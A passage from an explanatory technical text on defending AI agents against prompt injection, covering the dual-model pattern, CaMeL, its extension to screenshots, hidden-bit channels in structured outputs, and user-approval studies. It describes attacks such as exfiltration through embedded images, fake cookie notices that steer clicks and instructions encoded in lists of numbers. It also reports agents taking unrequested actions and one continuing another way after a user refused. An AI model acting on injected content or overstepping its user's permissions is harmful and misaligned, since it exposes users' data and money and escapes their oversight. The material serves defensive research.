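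### The dual-model pattern

Free text is safer if no model with tools receives it. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads material from outsiders. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

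Suppose a user asks for a summary of a poster attached to an email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the poster and store it as VAR1. A second command has the controller get a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model and store it as VAR2, and a third has it display VAR2. Instructions in the poster can't reach the privileged model because it handles only the variable names. The only output from the quarantined model that Willison lets the controller pass to the privileged model is a category that the controller has checked against a fixed list.

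The user still reads the summary, which could contain a lie or a request to paste private data into a website. Willison also warns that links and embedded images can send private data to an attacker's server. An embedded image can do this as soon as the software displays it. The controller should therefore show the image-reading model's text without active links or images.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The table applies the designs to images.

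| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious image can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the user's request into one of several fixed actions and never receives the results | Nothing, if the image is among those results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside material | Change what an action contains, such as the body of an email |
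| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each file and returns a checked value | Falsify the value for its own file |
| Dual model | The planner refers to the reader's output only by name | Falsify the stored output |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and readers | Falsify data the program uses |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's message after the first step | Influence the first step, if the image came with the message |

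Map-reduce is the closest to the receipt form. In one example, an assistant is asked to email this month's invoices to the accounting department. A separate reader answers only whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the assistant to send it to the accountants, but it can't make the assistant send other files.

### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern doesn't protect data that the privileged model refers to only by name. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. An instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the address.

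Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted version of Python. Separate software runs the program and attaches a record to every value, showing its sources and who may read it. Because the notes are untrusted, the software marks any address taken from them as untrusted too. Before each action, it checks these records against a policy, which may, for example, allow email to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

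Checking the format of the address would not be enough, because an attacker's address is as valid as Bob's, and the part before the @ sign can hold a short instruction. CaMeL keeps such text away from the planner, so an injection can only change a value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out, the policies are designed to control those values.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, calendars and similar tools while attackers try to divert them. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defenses, with a modest drop in completed tasks. Those defenses were disabling unneeded tools, marking outside text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

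FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had appropriate policies. With the policy checks turned off, it let practical attacks through, as did every other design that Costa and colleagues tested. Separating the models is therefore not enough without good policies. *SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has its own policy, the guarantee holds only if those policies are correct and complete. CaMeL's developers also list having to write and maintain policies as a limitation.

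### Extending CaMeL to screenshots

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before each step, but CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to see outside material. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the planner write the complete plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. At a branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second quarantined model compares the description with what the planner expected, such as a cookie notice, and returns yes or no. The vision model also supplies the coordinates for clicks.

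These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The protected agent used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models when allowed five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. An operator would need a way to tell which attempt had worked. The results depended mostly on the planning model, so newer planners may do better.

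An image can't add a step to the plan, but it can still mislead the agent as it carries out the plan. A click position on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels carries about 21 bits and can't give an order, but it may be the position of the attacker's button. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click might close a notice or delete a file.

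The researchers tried two additional checks. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, which exposed the fake notice in simple banners but not in more elaborate ones. The other asked a second vision model to confirm the click, but that model had trouble catching fake cookie notices without also blocking harmless pages. An attack with small pixel changes got past this second check even at a strict setting that produced many false alarms.

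### False values, repeated calls and open-ended tasks

The image-reading model can still pass on false information when the number of bits is limited. An instruction on a receipt for 12.50 could tell the model to report 1,250.00, which the form also permits. Jacob and colleagues count such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection, but the business loses money either way. Ordinary code can compare the amount with the card payment or hold large claims for review. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent uses the median score of all reviews, so a single corrupted review has little effect.

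The limit also applies to one form at a time. Sixteen receipts can carry 503 bits, more than the 480 bits needed for the 60-character instruction. This is harmless if accounting software only adds up the amounts, but a language model that receives a long list of numbers might decode them as text. A list within a single form can carry as much. The bug-fixing agent's form records a file number, two line numbers and one of eight roles for each suspicious place in the code. With 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, that makes 34 bits per place, so 15 places could carry the same instruction. Jacob and colleagues recommend a small maximum length for lists to prevent such decoding. An operator should also limit how many images one sender can submit, because many small false claims can add up to a large one.

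Some tasks don't fit a form. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The agent can't choose its actions without knowing what the tasks are, and an outsider may have written some of them. A photograph of a handwritten list poses the same problem. The operator can offer a fixed set of task types, but then the agent can't do any other type of task on the list. Someone who wants help with a photographed assembly manual needs free text. The system can display that text as long as no model with tools receives it.

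### User confirmation and limited permissions

Trail of Bits recommended requiring explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. How much this helps depends on how carefully people check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

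| Who decided | Requests for approval | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who reviewed each action individually still approved two in five of the unrequested ones. Standing rules let more through, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules set to "never" blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

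Some of the extra actions the agent in this study took on its own initiative looked helpful, and people might be more suspicious of a payment to a stranger. On the other hand, more than a third of the actions were unrequested, and the session lasted only minutes. Someone who sees one attack among thousands of harmless requests would probably be less attentive.

Reports from actual use also show that user approval can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) finds that software practitioners may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard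 to undo. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued another way.

A form makes confirmation easier. The software can show the receipt next to the amount, date and category, so the user can compare them in seconds. It can ask the user to confirm only when the amount is above a limit or doesn't match the card payment.

Restricting permissions limits the damage when nobody notices an attack. The receipt program needs permission to add an expense, but not to send money, change a supplier's bank details or read email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it leak data in a plausible message, so the software should also check each message's recipient and contents. A spending cap limits losses even if every other check fails. If the program can approve at most 200 per receipt and 1,000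 per sender each month, false receipts from one sender can't cost more than 1,000 a month without a person's approval.
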